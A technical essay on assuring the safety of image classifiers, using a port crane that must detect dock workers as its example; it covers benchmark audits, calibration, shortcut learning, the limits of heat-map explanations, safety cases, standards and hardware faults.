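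Speed also matters, because a crane moving at one metre per second would travel two metres if a vision-language model took two seconds to answer. Such a model could do less urgent jobs, such as checking whether fog has taken the crane outside its operational design domain. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), two older general models recognised 72% and 73% of the road and environmental conditions in their test images, which is too few to rely on without another check.

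### Automated search

Bakhshi Germi's remedy is to let software choose the architecture and hyperparameters. If $a$ is a design, $w_a$ the weights that training gives it, and $A_{\text{val}}$ its score on the validation set, the search looks for

$$a^* = \arg\max_a A_{\text{val}}(a, w_a)$$

This can cover far more designs than an expert could try by hand, but the choice inherits any defect in $A_{\text{val}}$.

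Wrong labels can change how networks rank. Of the ten networks that Volkov and colleagues tested, EfficientNetV2 ranked third on the original ImageNet labels but fell to fifth on the corrected labels, behind two networks that a search using the original labels would have rejected.

A search can also miss a serious weakness that the validation set does not cover. Hesse and colleagues compared ordinary training with a modern recipe that lasted 600 passes through the data. Average accuracy rose from 79% to 80%, so a search for accuracy on clean pictures would choose the recipe. But the share of that accuracy kept on corrupted pictures fell from 50% to 6%. They suspect that the recipe fits networks too closely to the training images. Training length alone cannot explain the drop, because the share fell to 4% in a version with 100 passes. A drop this large needs an independent repeat.

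Even with perfect labels, the best score in a large search is partly due to luck. If 100 designs all have a true accuracy of 95% and are scored on the same 1,000 validation images, each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, the best design will score about 96.7%, although it is no better than the rest. The developer needs fresh test images to estimate the chosen design's accuracy.

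A search can optimise for more than accuracy. Hesse and colleagues combine their nine qualities into one score, with weights that the user can change. For a crane, a weighted average is risky because a network's small size and high accuracy could offset its poor robustness. It would be safer to reject every design that takes too long or misses too many people in any important condition, and then optimise only among the rest.

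### Is architecture a separate source of failure?

In most of these experiments, architecture changes how severely another problem affects the classifier. Transformers lose less accuracy than convolutional networks when images are corrupted, but both lose a lot. If a training set has no images of wet-weather clothing, a different network may make fewer errors as a result, but changing the network does not add the missing images.

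Image size and network compression are better candidates for separate concerns. If a classifier misses a dock worker because shrinking the image reduced him to a few pixels, the cause is the design, however good the original image was. If a classifier with four-bit weights misses people whom the full network recognised, the training data cannot explain the difference.

Underspecification fits poorly under Bakhshi Germi's heading, because networks with the same architecture and data can have different weaknesses. It fits better in Abrecht and colleagues' category of network characteristics, which includes the side effects of choices made in building the model.

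A developer can often find the cause of a classifier's failure by training several designs on the same images, each with several random seeds. Suppose some networks fail to recognize a dockworker in a wet raincoat. If only one design fails, and it does so with every seed, the design is probably at fault. If the result changes with the seed, the training images do not determine whether a network learns to recognize him, and the developer should add pictures of people in wet raincoats and test on such pictures separately. If every network fails, the training images are the likeliest cause, unless all the networks received the same downscaled images, in which case the downscaling could have removed the detail they needed.

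## Audits of benchmarks and performance metrics

Any comparison of networks depends on the test images and on how the developer counts errors. Suppose a developer tests two networks for the crane on 10,000 images, 100 of which show people. Network A misses two people and stops the crane needlessly 198 times, while Network B misses 40 people and stops it needlessly ten times. The last column of the table gives a weight of 1,000 to each missed person and 1 to each needless stop.

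| | Missed people | Needless stops | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 198 | 98.0% | 2,198 |
| Network B | 40 | 10 | 99.5% | 40,010 |
| Always *empty* | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 100,000 |

B is more accurate than A, though it misses two people in five. A program that labels every image *empty* is also more accurate than A. This is the fifth concern on Bakhshi Germi's list, imperfect metrics and benchmarks.

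### Who sets the weights

The figure of 1,000 is a judgement, but almost any sensible figure gives the same winner in this test. If a miss is $w$ times as bad as a needless stop, A's errors are less harmful in total when $2w + 198 < 40w + 10$, which holds for any $w$ above about 5.

The result depends more on how often people appear. They are in 1% of the test images, but might be in only one frame in 100,000 on a fenced quay. With the same error rates, the weighted errors over ten million frames from that quay would total about 202,000 for A and 50,000 for B, so B would be better at the same weight of 1,000. The developer therefore needs to combine the weights with frequencies recorded at the site.

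The ranking of close competitors is also more sensitive to the weight. A third network that misses three people and stops needlessly 20 times would rank below A at a weight of 1,000 (3,020 against 2,198) and above it at 100 (320 against 398). Reporting the weight at which the order changes, here 178, is more informative than reporting the weighted total at a single weight.

Abrecht and colleagues suggest deriving each error's weight from an analysis of its effect on safety. Bakhshi Germi would have outside experts design the metric, which makes sense because the port pays for needless stops, while the dockers could be hurt if the system misses something. The experts should fix the weights before anyone sees the test results. Bakhshi Germi also warns that a bad cost function can stop training from converging, but this applies only if the developer uses the metric for training as well as testing.

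### Calibration

A developer who sets a threshold on the scores also needs to know whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. The common measure, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

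$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Suppose a network gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.70, of which 24 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a network useful. If 1% of frames show people, a program that always answers *empty* with a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of zero but misses every person.

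*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had become worse even as networks made fewer errors. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a temperature chosen on held-out images. The highest score stays the highest, so accuracy does not change. However, scaling can change the behaviour of a crane that stops when the probability of *person* passes 0.20. Without scaling, raw scores of 1.0 for *person*, 0.5 for *vehicle* and 2.5 for *empty* give *person* a probability of 0.16, and the crane keeps moving. With a temperature of 2, the probability rises to 0.26 and the crane stops.

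Recalibration works well on images like those used to tune it. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), temperature scaling and similar methods cut the expected calibration error of medical image networks by 54% to 77% in six tests. Recalibration works much less well when the images differ from those used for tuning, as Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. More recent methods have reduced this problem but not solved it. The method in *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) had the lowest overall error among comparable methods on corrupted small photographs, but calibration error still rose with the severity of the corruption for every method tested, including this one.

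Recalibration can increase calibration error. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) added artificial cloud to satellite images at five levels. By the fourth level, temperature scaling gave a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than no recalibration. However, average loss was still lower with temperature scaling at the fifth level, so whether recalibration helped depended on the metric.

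AUROC can miss poor calibration, as it did with the new scanner in pathology. In *CRS-Bench*, two networks still separated skin images well after corruption, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.113 and 0.094. The crane's developer should therefore check calibration on images from each important condition, especially for the *person* scores, because empty frames dominate the average.

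### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Small choices in collecting test images can greatly change a classifier's measured accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they took photographs of about the same age as the originals from the same website, Flickr, and had online workers check them under nearly the same instructions. Networks from a decade of research scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set. The best ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

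Sampling error cannot explain the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set, because with 10,000 images it is at most about one percentage point. The choice of images explains much more of the drop. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the test set from the same pool of images and removed wrong labels from each by hand.

| How they chose the images | Workers who accepted the label, on average | Average change in accuracy |
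|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers accepted the label | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest acceptance in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in the first row to a flaw in how new images were matched to original ImageNet images. The matching relied on the share of workers who accepted each image, which was imprecise because only about ten workers had judged each one. The Flickr pool contained many unclear photographs, so a Flickr image accepted by seven of ten workers was quite likely an unclear one that had scored well by chance. An original ImageNet image with the same score was more likely to be clear because it had already passed a quality filter. Matching the two therefore made the new test set harder.

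Image classifiers were on average 11.7 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet-v2, a replication of ImageNet, than on the original dataset. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers per image whether it matched its label, and average acceptance was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the accuracy drop remained unexplained.

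The correction makes the networks look less fragile, but it also confirms that a score depends heavily on which images people keep. If the port's staff discard every frame where they struggle to see the docker, the crane's score will rise, but the crane will be no safer.

### Using one test set many times

Recht and colleagues tested networks on new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and about 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. This is evidence against the networks having become adapted to the original test images, which researchers had been using to compare networks for almost ten years. Such adaptation would have made later networks gain less on the new images than on the old ones.

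They point out that this check would miss inflation that affected every network equally. They also suggest that the networks may have been too similar for repeated selection to overfit to the test set.

The crane may be more vulnerable to this problem. Its test set has only 100 images of people, while ImageNet's has 50,000 images, so a developer who keeps adjusting the network is much more likely to mistake a lucky result for a real improvement.

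### Overlap and shortcuts

Leakage can inflate a score much more than reuse can. Neighbouring slices of an MRI scan look almost the same, so choosing test images at random can put near-copies of training images in the test set. *More slices, less truth* notes that studies that choose test images this way usually report accuracy above 95%, while studies that test on patients who were not in the training set report 60% to 90%. These studies differ in other ways too, so leakage may not account for the whole gap.

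Deleting duplicate files can still leave related images in both the training and test sets. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* describes a classifier that made no errors on its test set. The researchers had removed identical files, but this method cannot detect neighbouring slices or a recompressed copy of the same image. They had no patient identifiers, so they could not rule out that the same patients appeared in both sets, and they treated the perfect score with caution.

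Even a clean split between training and test images does not help if the label correlates with the source of the image, as it did with the COVID-19 X-rays. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* pooled retinal photographs from several collections. All the images of diabetic retinopathy came from a collection with files 1,024 pixels wide, and all the others were 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width separated diabetic retinopathy from the rest in 11,221 of 11,223 images. A network receives resized images, but resizing can leave traces of the original size, such as a difference in sharpness.

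A developer can easily repeat this check by trying to predict the label from the file size, camera and time of recording alone. If that works, a high test score is weak evidence that the network recognises people.

### Hidden subgroups

Even when a test is free of leakage, an average score can hide a dangerous weakness. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

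A radiologist noticed the pattern by reviewing the network's errors. Another method is to label likely subgroups in advance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for hip fractures and showed that a network found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so the network missed about four of them, though the difference was statistically significant.

Software can also search for subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped images by the features the network computed from them. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a group with many errors and in 84% of the images in a group with few errors. But the same method barely separated the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

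*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups X-rays by their proportions of broad shapes and fine detail, without using the network's features. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and label mix, in some cases nearly twice as much. Results were often much worse for images with an unusual balance of the two, but were sometimes better. Developers can therefore use the grouping to decide which images to examine, but they still have to find the cause of the differences.

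Audits for hidden subgroups do not always find serious failures. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial X-ray product that checks the position of tubes and catheters. Its performance was mostly consistent across device types and weakest for thin catheters inserted through the arm. Several of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, and some subgroups were small. The study sensibly assessed position only in images that contained a device, because easy images without one would have raised the average. In the crane example, the 9,900 images without people raise the accuracy in the same way.

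### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general AI models answer easy questions correctly every time. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, and more than half of the questions include images. Each of 18 models received every question six times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. The five models averaged 85.8%, compared with the 61% (0.97¹⁶) expected if every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right. They did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions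 it got right only sometimes.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. Reasoning at length instead of briefly raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during the test's design, so the scores do not estimate error rates in ordinary use. The models also differ from the crane's classifier, whose fixed weights normally give the same image the same label every time. The variants are more relevant, since a camera records many slightly different images of one scene.

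How consistent the crane's network must be from frame to frame depends on the type of error. A single wrong frame can cause a needless stop. At ten frames a second, network A's false-alarm rate of 2% means about 720 false alarms an hour, and the operator would probably switch the system off. To avoid hitting someone, the crane needs only one detection in time. If network B's misses were independent, it would miss a person in all ten frames of a second only about once in 10,000 times (0.4¹⁰), but neighbouring frames are so alike that B may well miss the same crouching docker in every one. The developer should therefore use whole video sequences to count people detected in time and stops per hour.

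### When the order of the networks is enough

Rankings were much more stable than scores in both the ImageNet and the consistency tests. The networks kept almost the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. In *Humanity's First Exam*, ranking the 18 models by consistency instead of single attempts swapped only two pairs of adjacent models, although the scores of some models fell by 50 points.

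This stability helps a developer choose among networks, as long as the new test measures the same thing. The ranking may change under a different metric, as it does for networks A and B. *Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* measured the agreement between rankings by accuracy and by ECE on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Agreement was about 0.4 to 0.6 in most conditions and close to zero under severe sensor noise.

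A benchmark can rank networks correctly without showing that the best one is good enough for a given use. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set and fitted a formula relating networks' accuracy on it to their accuracy on the original. By that formula, networks that scored 80% and 78% on the original would score about 69% and 66% on the new one. The first is still better, but its error rate rises from 20% to 31%. If a crane uses such a network to detect people, a port deciding whether to let it work near them needs to know how often it misses them.

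### Test sets built from hazards

Bakhshi Germi also proposes listing the hazardous situations for a task and making sure that the test set covers them. WildDash, a public set of road scenes from the Austrian Institute of Technology, is an example. Its designers started from a checklist of camera hazards, such as glare, a dirty windscreen or an object hidden behind another. They compared a network's performance with and without each hazard, and included some images so poor that the network should decline to answer. WildDash tests networks that label every pixel, but the procedure would suit classifiers too.

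Suppose a network that detects people in a crane's path misses 30% of those who appear at dusk in the rain, and these cases make up 2% of the total. A random test with 100 people would include about two such cases, too few to reveal the problem, but a test built around this hazard, with 300 such cases, would reveal it clearly.

The hazard test does not measure how often people cross the quay at dusk in the rain, so the developer still needs a random sample of ordinary operation. The developer can then estimate the risk from each hazard by multiplying its miss rate by its frequency and severity. Without those frequencies, a low average score on a hazard test may only mean that its designers chose difficult images.

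The checklist covers only what its designers thought of, a weakness that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also see in labelling subgroups in advance. The designers might list rain and dusk but overlook dockers who crouch to free a container lock. They can add such cases later by inspecting errors and searching for clusters.

Difficult test images also need careful checking. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 groups of questions and removed 64 because too few people could answer the first question in the group. They removed another 115 after an audit found ambiguity, wrong reference answers and similar faults.

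*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes reporting separate results for relevant subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. To produce these results, developers need records of the patient, the scanner and similar details, so they have to decide what to record before they collect the images.

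Bakhshi Germi suggests that companies share hazard test sets to reduce the cost. If anyone can download the images, however, some will end up in training sets. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. A group of ports could do the same by having an outside body hold the images and run the tests.

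## Tests of explanation methods, and safety arguments that do without them

A hazard test may show that the crane's network misses dockers at dusk in the rain, but not why. Its training data may have included too little dark clothing, or it may have learned to rely on the colour of dry asphalt. Bakhshi Germi lists this lack of insight as his sixth concern, black-box behaviour.

Opacity is dangerous because it hides other faults until they hurt someone. It does not cause injuries directly, and a network that detected every person in time would be safe even if nobody understood it.

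In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "stop for people" to the code that implements it and work out what happens if that code is wrong. Standard failure analysis depends on knowing what each component does, but ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and no single weight represents a person. Bakhshi Germi adds that faults in traditional software are deterministic and reproducible, unlike those in deep learning. This overstates the difference for a released network, because its weights are fixed. An engineer can reproduce the network's fault but has no obvious way to find its cause.

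### How to make a heat map

A heat map colours each pixel by its influence on the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If $S$ is the raw score for *person* and $x$ is the image, the map is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Each value is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation is the same as in training, but applied to the pixels instead of the weights.

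Consider a toy network with three pixels, two on a docker's jacket and one on the quay behind him:

$$S = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.5\,x_3$$

If the jacket pixels are 0.8 and 0.6, the ReLU is on and the gradient is (3, 3, 0.5), so the map highlights the jacket. If they are 0.4 and 0.3, the ReLU is off and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5). The map then highlights only the quay, even though brightening both jacket pixels by 0.3 would raise the score by 0.9.

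Integrated Gradients takes larger changes into account. It starts from a baseline, often a black image, and gradually turns it into the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. With the brighter jacket and a quay pixel of 0.9, the three pixels receive 0.69, 0.51 and 0.45, which add up to the full score of 1.65. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides the score among the pixels, but works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map.

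### Shortcuts that heat maps helped to find

A shortcut is an unintended cue that accompanies the correct label in the training images. Researchers call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to compare two accurate classifiers trained on the same photographs. For some horse pictures, one classifier's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the second classifier's answer, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari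 changed the answer from *car* to *horse*.

The classifier that relied on the tag was an older type based on Fisher vectors, not a neural network. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only when they used software to group similar maps.

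In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found shortcuts in networks they trained in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The training data had 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single hospital. The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or arrows drawn on the image.

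To check this, they swapped the side markers between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, DeGrave thinks doctors probably didn't use the tested models, because the doctors relied on laboratory tests for diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be required before clinical use. Their best argument is that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also work at other hospitals, so a network can pass a test there for the wrong reasons. In both studies, however, the heat maps only suggested where to look, and the stronger evidence came from changing the picture and checking whether the network's answer changed.

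### Maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that explains its decisions should change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients when passing backward through each ReLU, produced almost the same map throughout. Integrated Gradients gave an intermediate result: the outline of a bird remained visible, but the signs of the pixel values became unrelated to the original ones.

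*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed a modified test. The original test still shows that a convincing outline is poor evidence of what a network has learned, but it does not justify rejecting the method for every use.

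Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the watermark example. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The watermark was a useful clue only in the first case, and those networks relied on it. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals.

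Five heat-map methods highlighted the watermark under all three conditions, even for networks that had never seen it in training. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether it had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Clark and colleagues say that earlier successes need re-examination. This criticism does not apply to the horse tag finding, because cutting and pasting the tag changed the classifier's answers.

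Maps can also fail to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on known artefacts. They found that explanations were ineffective at revealing the artefacts when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the artefact was something like a blurred background.

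### Why the numbers can mislead

Some heat-map methods have appealing mathematical properties. A method is complete if the values for all features add up to the difference between the network's score and its average score on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if each feature gets the value it would get on its own whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, are both complete and linear. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such methods can do no better than random guessing at telling whether a network is sensitive to a feature.

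An example with a single feature shows why. Let $x$ be the strength of a watermark, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.5 in the picture. Completeness requires the watermark's value to be $f(0.5) - f(0)$. Network A scores 1 at every strength. Network B starts at 1, falls to −1 at a strength of 0.25, then rises in a straight line through 1 at 0.5 to 3 at 0.75. The watermark's value is 0 for both networks, yet changing its strength from 0.5 to 0.6 raises B's score by 0.8 and leaves A's unchanged.

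The theorem assumes a family of networks flexible enough to bend like B between the baseline and the picture, and ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition. It concerns the worst case, so it does not show that every heat map of a trained network is misleading. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring whole groups instead of single features.

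For practical use, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the network's outputs. The crane's developer could do this by recolouring a docker's jacket or replacing the asphalt behind him.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers pictures that a network had misclassified, with the correct labels, and asked them to choose the network's wrong answer from five options. The workers were right 73% of the time with heat maps and 81% without. In a second experiment with separate groups of workers, the figures were 63% and 73%. The maps did the most harm when the network had confused similar objects or relied on the background. The experiments used only 400 pictures. They also showed several kinds of map together, so a single well-chosen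 map might do better.

Heat maps can also make wrong answers more believable. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of nearly 1,000 people by Kim, Meister and colleagues, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. When they saw four possible answers with an explanation for each, they picked the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation at all.

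*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that in many such studies, people can often solve the task just by looking at the picture. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) avoided this problem by using software to judge the maps. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions.

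For each decision, they divided the share of the highlighting that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the picture. If 90% of the highlighting falls on a chest that covers 60% of the picture, the ratio is 1.5. They then tested whether a low ratio could identify diseases that the network had wrongly reported. At the training hospital, the ratio's AUROC for this was 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer, about the same as guessing. The distance between the network's score and its decision threshold did better, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.66.

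At the training hospital, the combined detector had learned that predictions with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, once confidence was taken into account. In Hanoi, the ratio was more informative for the convolutional network (0.62), but the relationship was reversed, so adding the ratio to the confidence-based detector made it worse. A ratio based on the whole chest is crude, and a more precise measure of location might work better. Still, Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test for both networks, so a map can depend on what a network has learned and still be a poor warning of its errors.

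### Looking inside vision models

Recent research tries to interpret a network's internal features instead of its pixels. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the original features $h$ as a longer list $a$ in which most entries are zero. Training it typically minimises

$$\lVert h - Wa \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term keeps the rewritten features accurate, and the second pushes entries towards zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a wheel.

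*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested features found by a sparse autoencoder in a classifier of aircraft types. Blurring the parts of an image where a selected feature was active weakened the classifier's answer more than blurring random parts. But suppressing the feature inside the network had a much smaller effect and did not change the final labels. The classifier probably spreads its evidence over many features, so identifying one feature explains little about the decision.

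Where a feature is active can also mislead, because a vision transformer mixes information from the whole image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose to activate.

Repairs have had more success. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identified internal features for misleading cues such as graffiti. Removing a single feature, found from one image, reduced the network's reliance on the cue almost as well as an existing correction method. Many networks may need such repairs, because *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that many decisions rely on a mix of relevant and irrelevant concepts. Some of that mixture may come from errors in translating features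 into concepts.

The crane's developer could use these tools to look for a feature that responds to dry asphalt, switch it off and see whether the scores for dockers change. This might expose a shortcut, but finding and removing one would not rule out others.

### A small safety case for the crane

Bakhshi Germi's remedy is a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe without fully explaining how the network works. Suppose the port claims that the crane, used within its operational design domain, will hit a person less than once in 25 years. It supports the claim with four sub-claims:

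| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People enter the crane's path at most 200 times a year | A year of video | Repairs may bring more people onto the quay |
| The network misses at most 0.1% of them | 3,000 independent approaches without a miss | All the recordings are from summer |
| The laser scanner detects at least 95% of the people the network misses | Trials with dummies | The dummies stood upright, but dockers also crouch |
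| The crane stops in time after either sensor detects a person | Brake tests with a full load | The rails were dry |

If every undetected person is hit and the brakes always work in time, the expected number of collisions is 200 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years, so the claim seems to hold.

Suppose four of the 200 people are dockers who crouch in dark raincoats. If the network misses half of them and the laser misses half of those, the crane will hit about one person a year. The developer can see that the claim fails without knowing why the network misses them.

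The safety argument could still succeed with more evidence. The developer could film 300 independent approaches by crouching dockers in raincoats from a stationary crane. If the network missed none of them, its miss rate for this group would probably be below 1%. The estimate would then be about one collision in 33 years, which meets the target if the other sub-claims hold.

Heat maps are most useful here for finding reasons to doubt the network. If a map suggests that the network relies on yellow jackets, the developer should test the network on people in other clothes. A map that highlights the docker is only weak support for the second sub-claim.

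### Can a safety case argue around ignorance?

The company that writes a safety case usually wants approval for its machine, and it chooses which evidence to present. It can also leave out dangers it has not thought of. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe.

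The reply is that explanation methods do not remove this ignorance either, while a good safety case lets other people notice it. A docker who knows nothing about neural networks can read the table and point out that people crouch to free container locks. This reply is convincing only if independent reviewers see the evidence and can stop the crane from entering service. Dangers that nobody thought of remain a problem, so the port also needs to record near misses and revise the case when they contradict a sub-claim.

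### Guidance on writing the argument

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, sets out what a safety case should address and calls for independent assessment. Bakhshi Germi notes that the standard gives little practical guidance on design and development. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) follows the development process more closely. It has six stages, from defining the system's scope to deployment, and provides a template for the argument at each stage.

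ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, also covers assurance arguments. AMLAS fits the crane best because it is not limited to road vehicles. Its data stage should also prompt the developer to ask why all the recordings are from summer. None of the three documents gives a miss rate below which a network is safe enough.

### What IEC 61508 and EU law require

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. Developers may use a technique that is "not recommended" if they justify it. The entry doesn't cover networks that detect people, so Bakhshi Germi's statement that the standard advises against AI at level 2 or higher is too broad. Such a network would still be hard to certify, because the standard expects developers to trace safety requirements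 through the software. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in 2024, offers guidance rather than binding requirements.

In December 2026, the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive still applies to new cranes. It does not mention machine learning, but it requires manufacturers to assess risks and design control systems so that faults do not create hazardous situations. The new machinery regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires outside assessment of self-evolving safety components. It also requires self-evolving control systems to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, which could help investigators in a case like Ståhl and Romani's forklift.

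The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and provide for human oversight. The systems must also be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. The Act does not prescribe heat maps or any other explanation method. These duties do not yet apply to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, and they do not apply directly to machinery, which the May 2026 simplification package removed from this regime.

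## Fault injection and radiation tests of the hardware

None of the four sub-claims in the crane's safety case covers the hardware that runs the network. A year of recorded video shows how often the network makes mistakes on a working processor, but not what happens when the processor malfunctions. Defective hardware is seventh on Bakhshi Germi's list of concerns, and the defect can be anywhere from the camera to the power supply.

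| Part | Example of a fault | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dead pixels, a cracked lens or a frozen picture | The network classifies a damaged or outdated image |
| Data link | Lost or altered data | Part of the frame is missing or wrong |
| Memory | A bit changes in a stored weight | The network uses the wrong weight for every later frame |
| Processor | A wrong result, a delay or a freeze | The label is wrong, late or missing |
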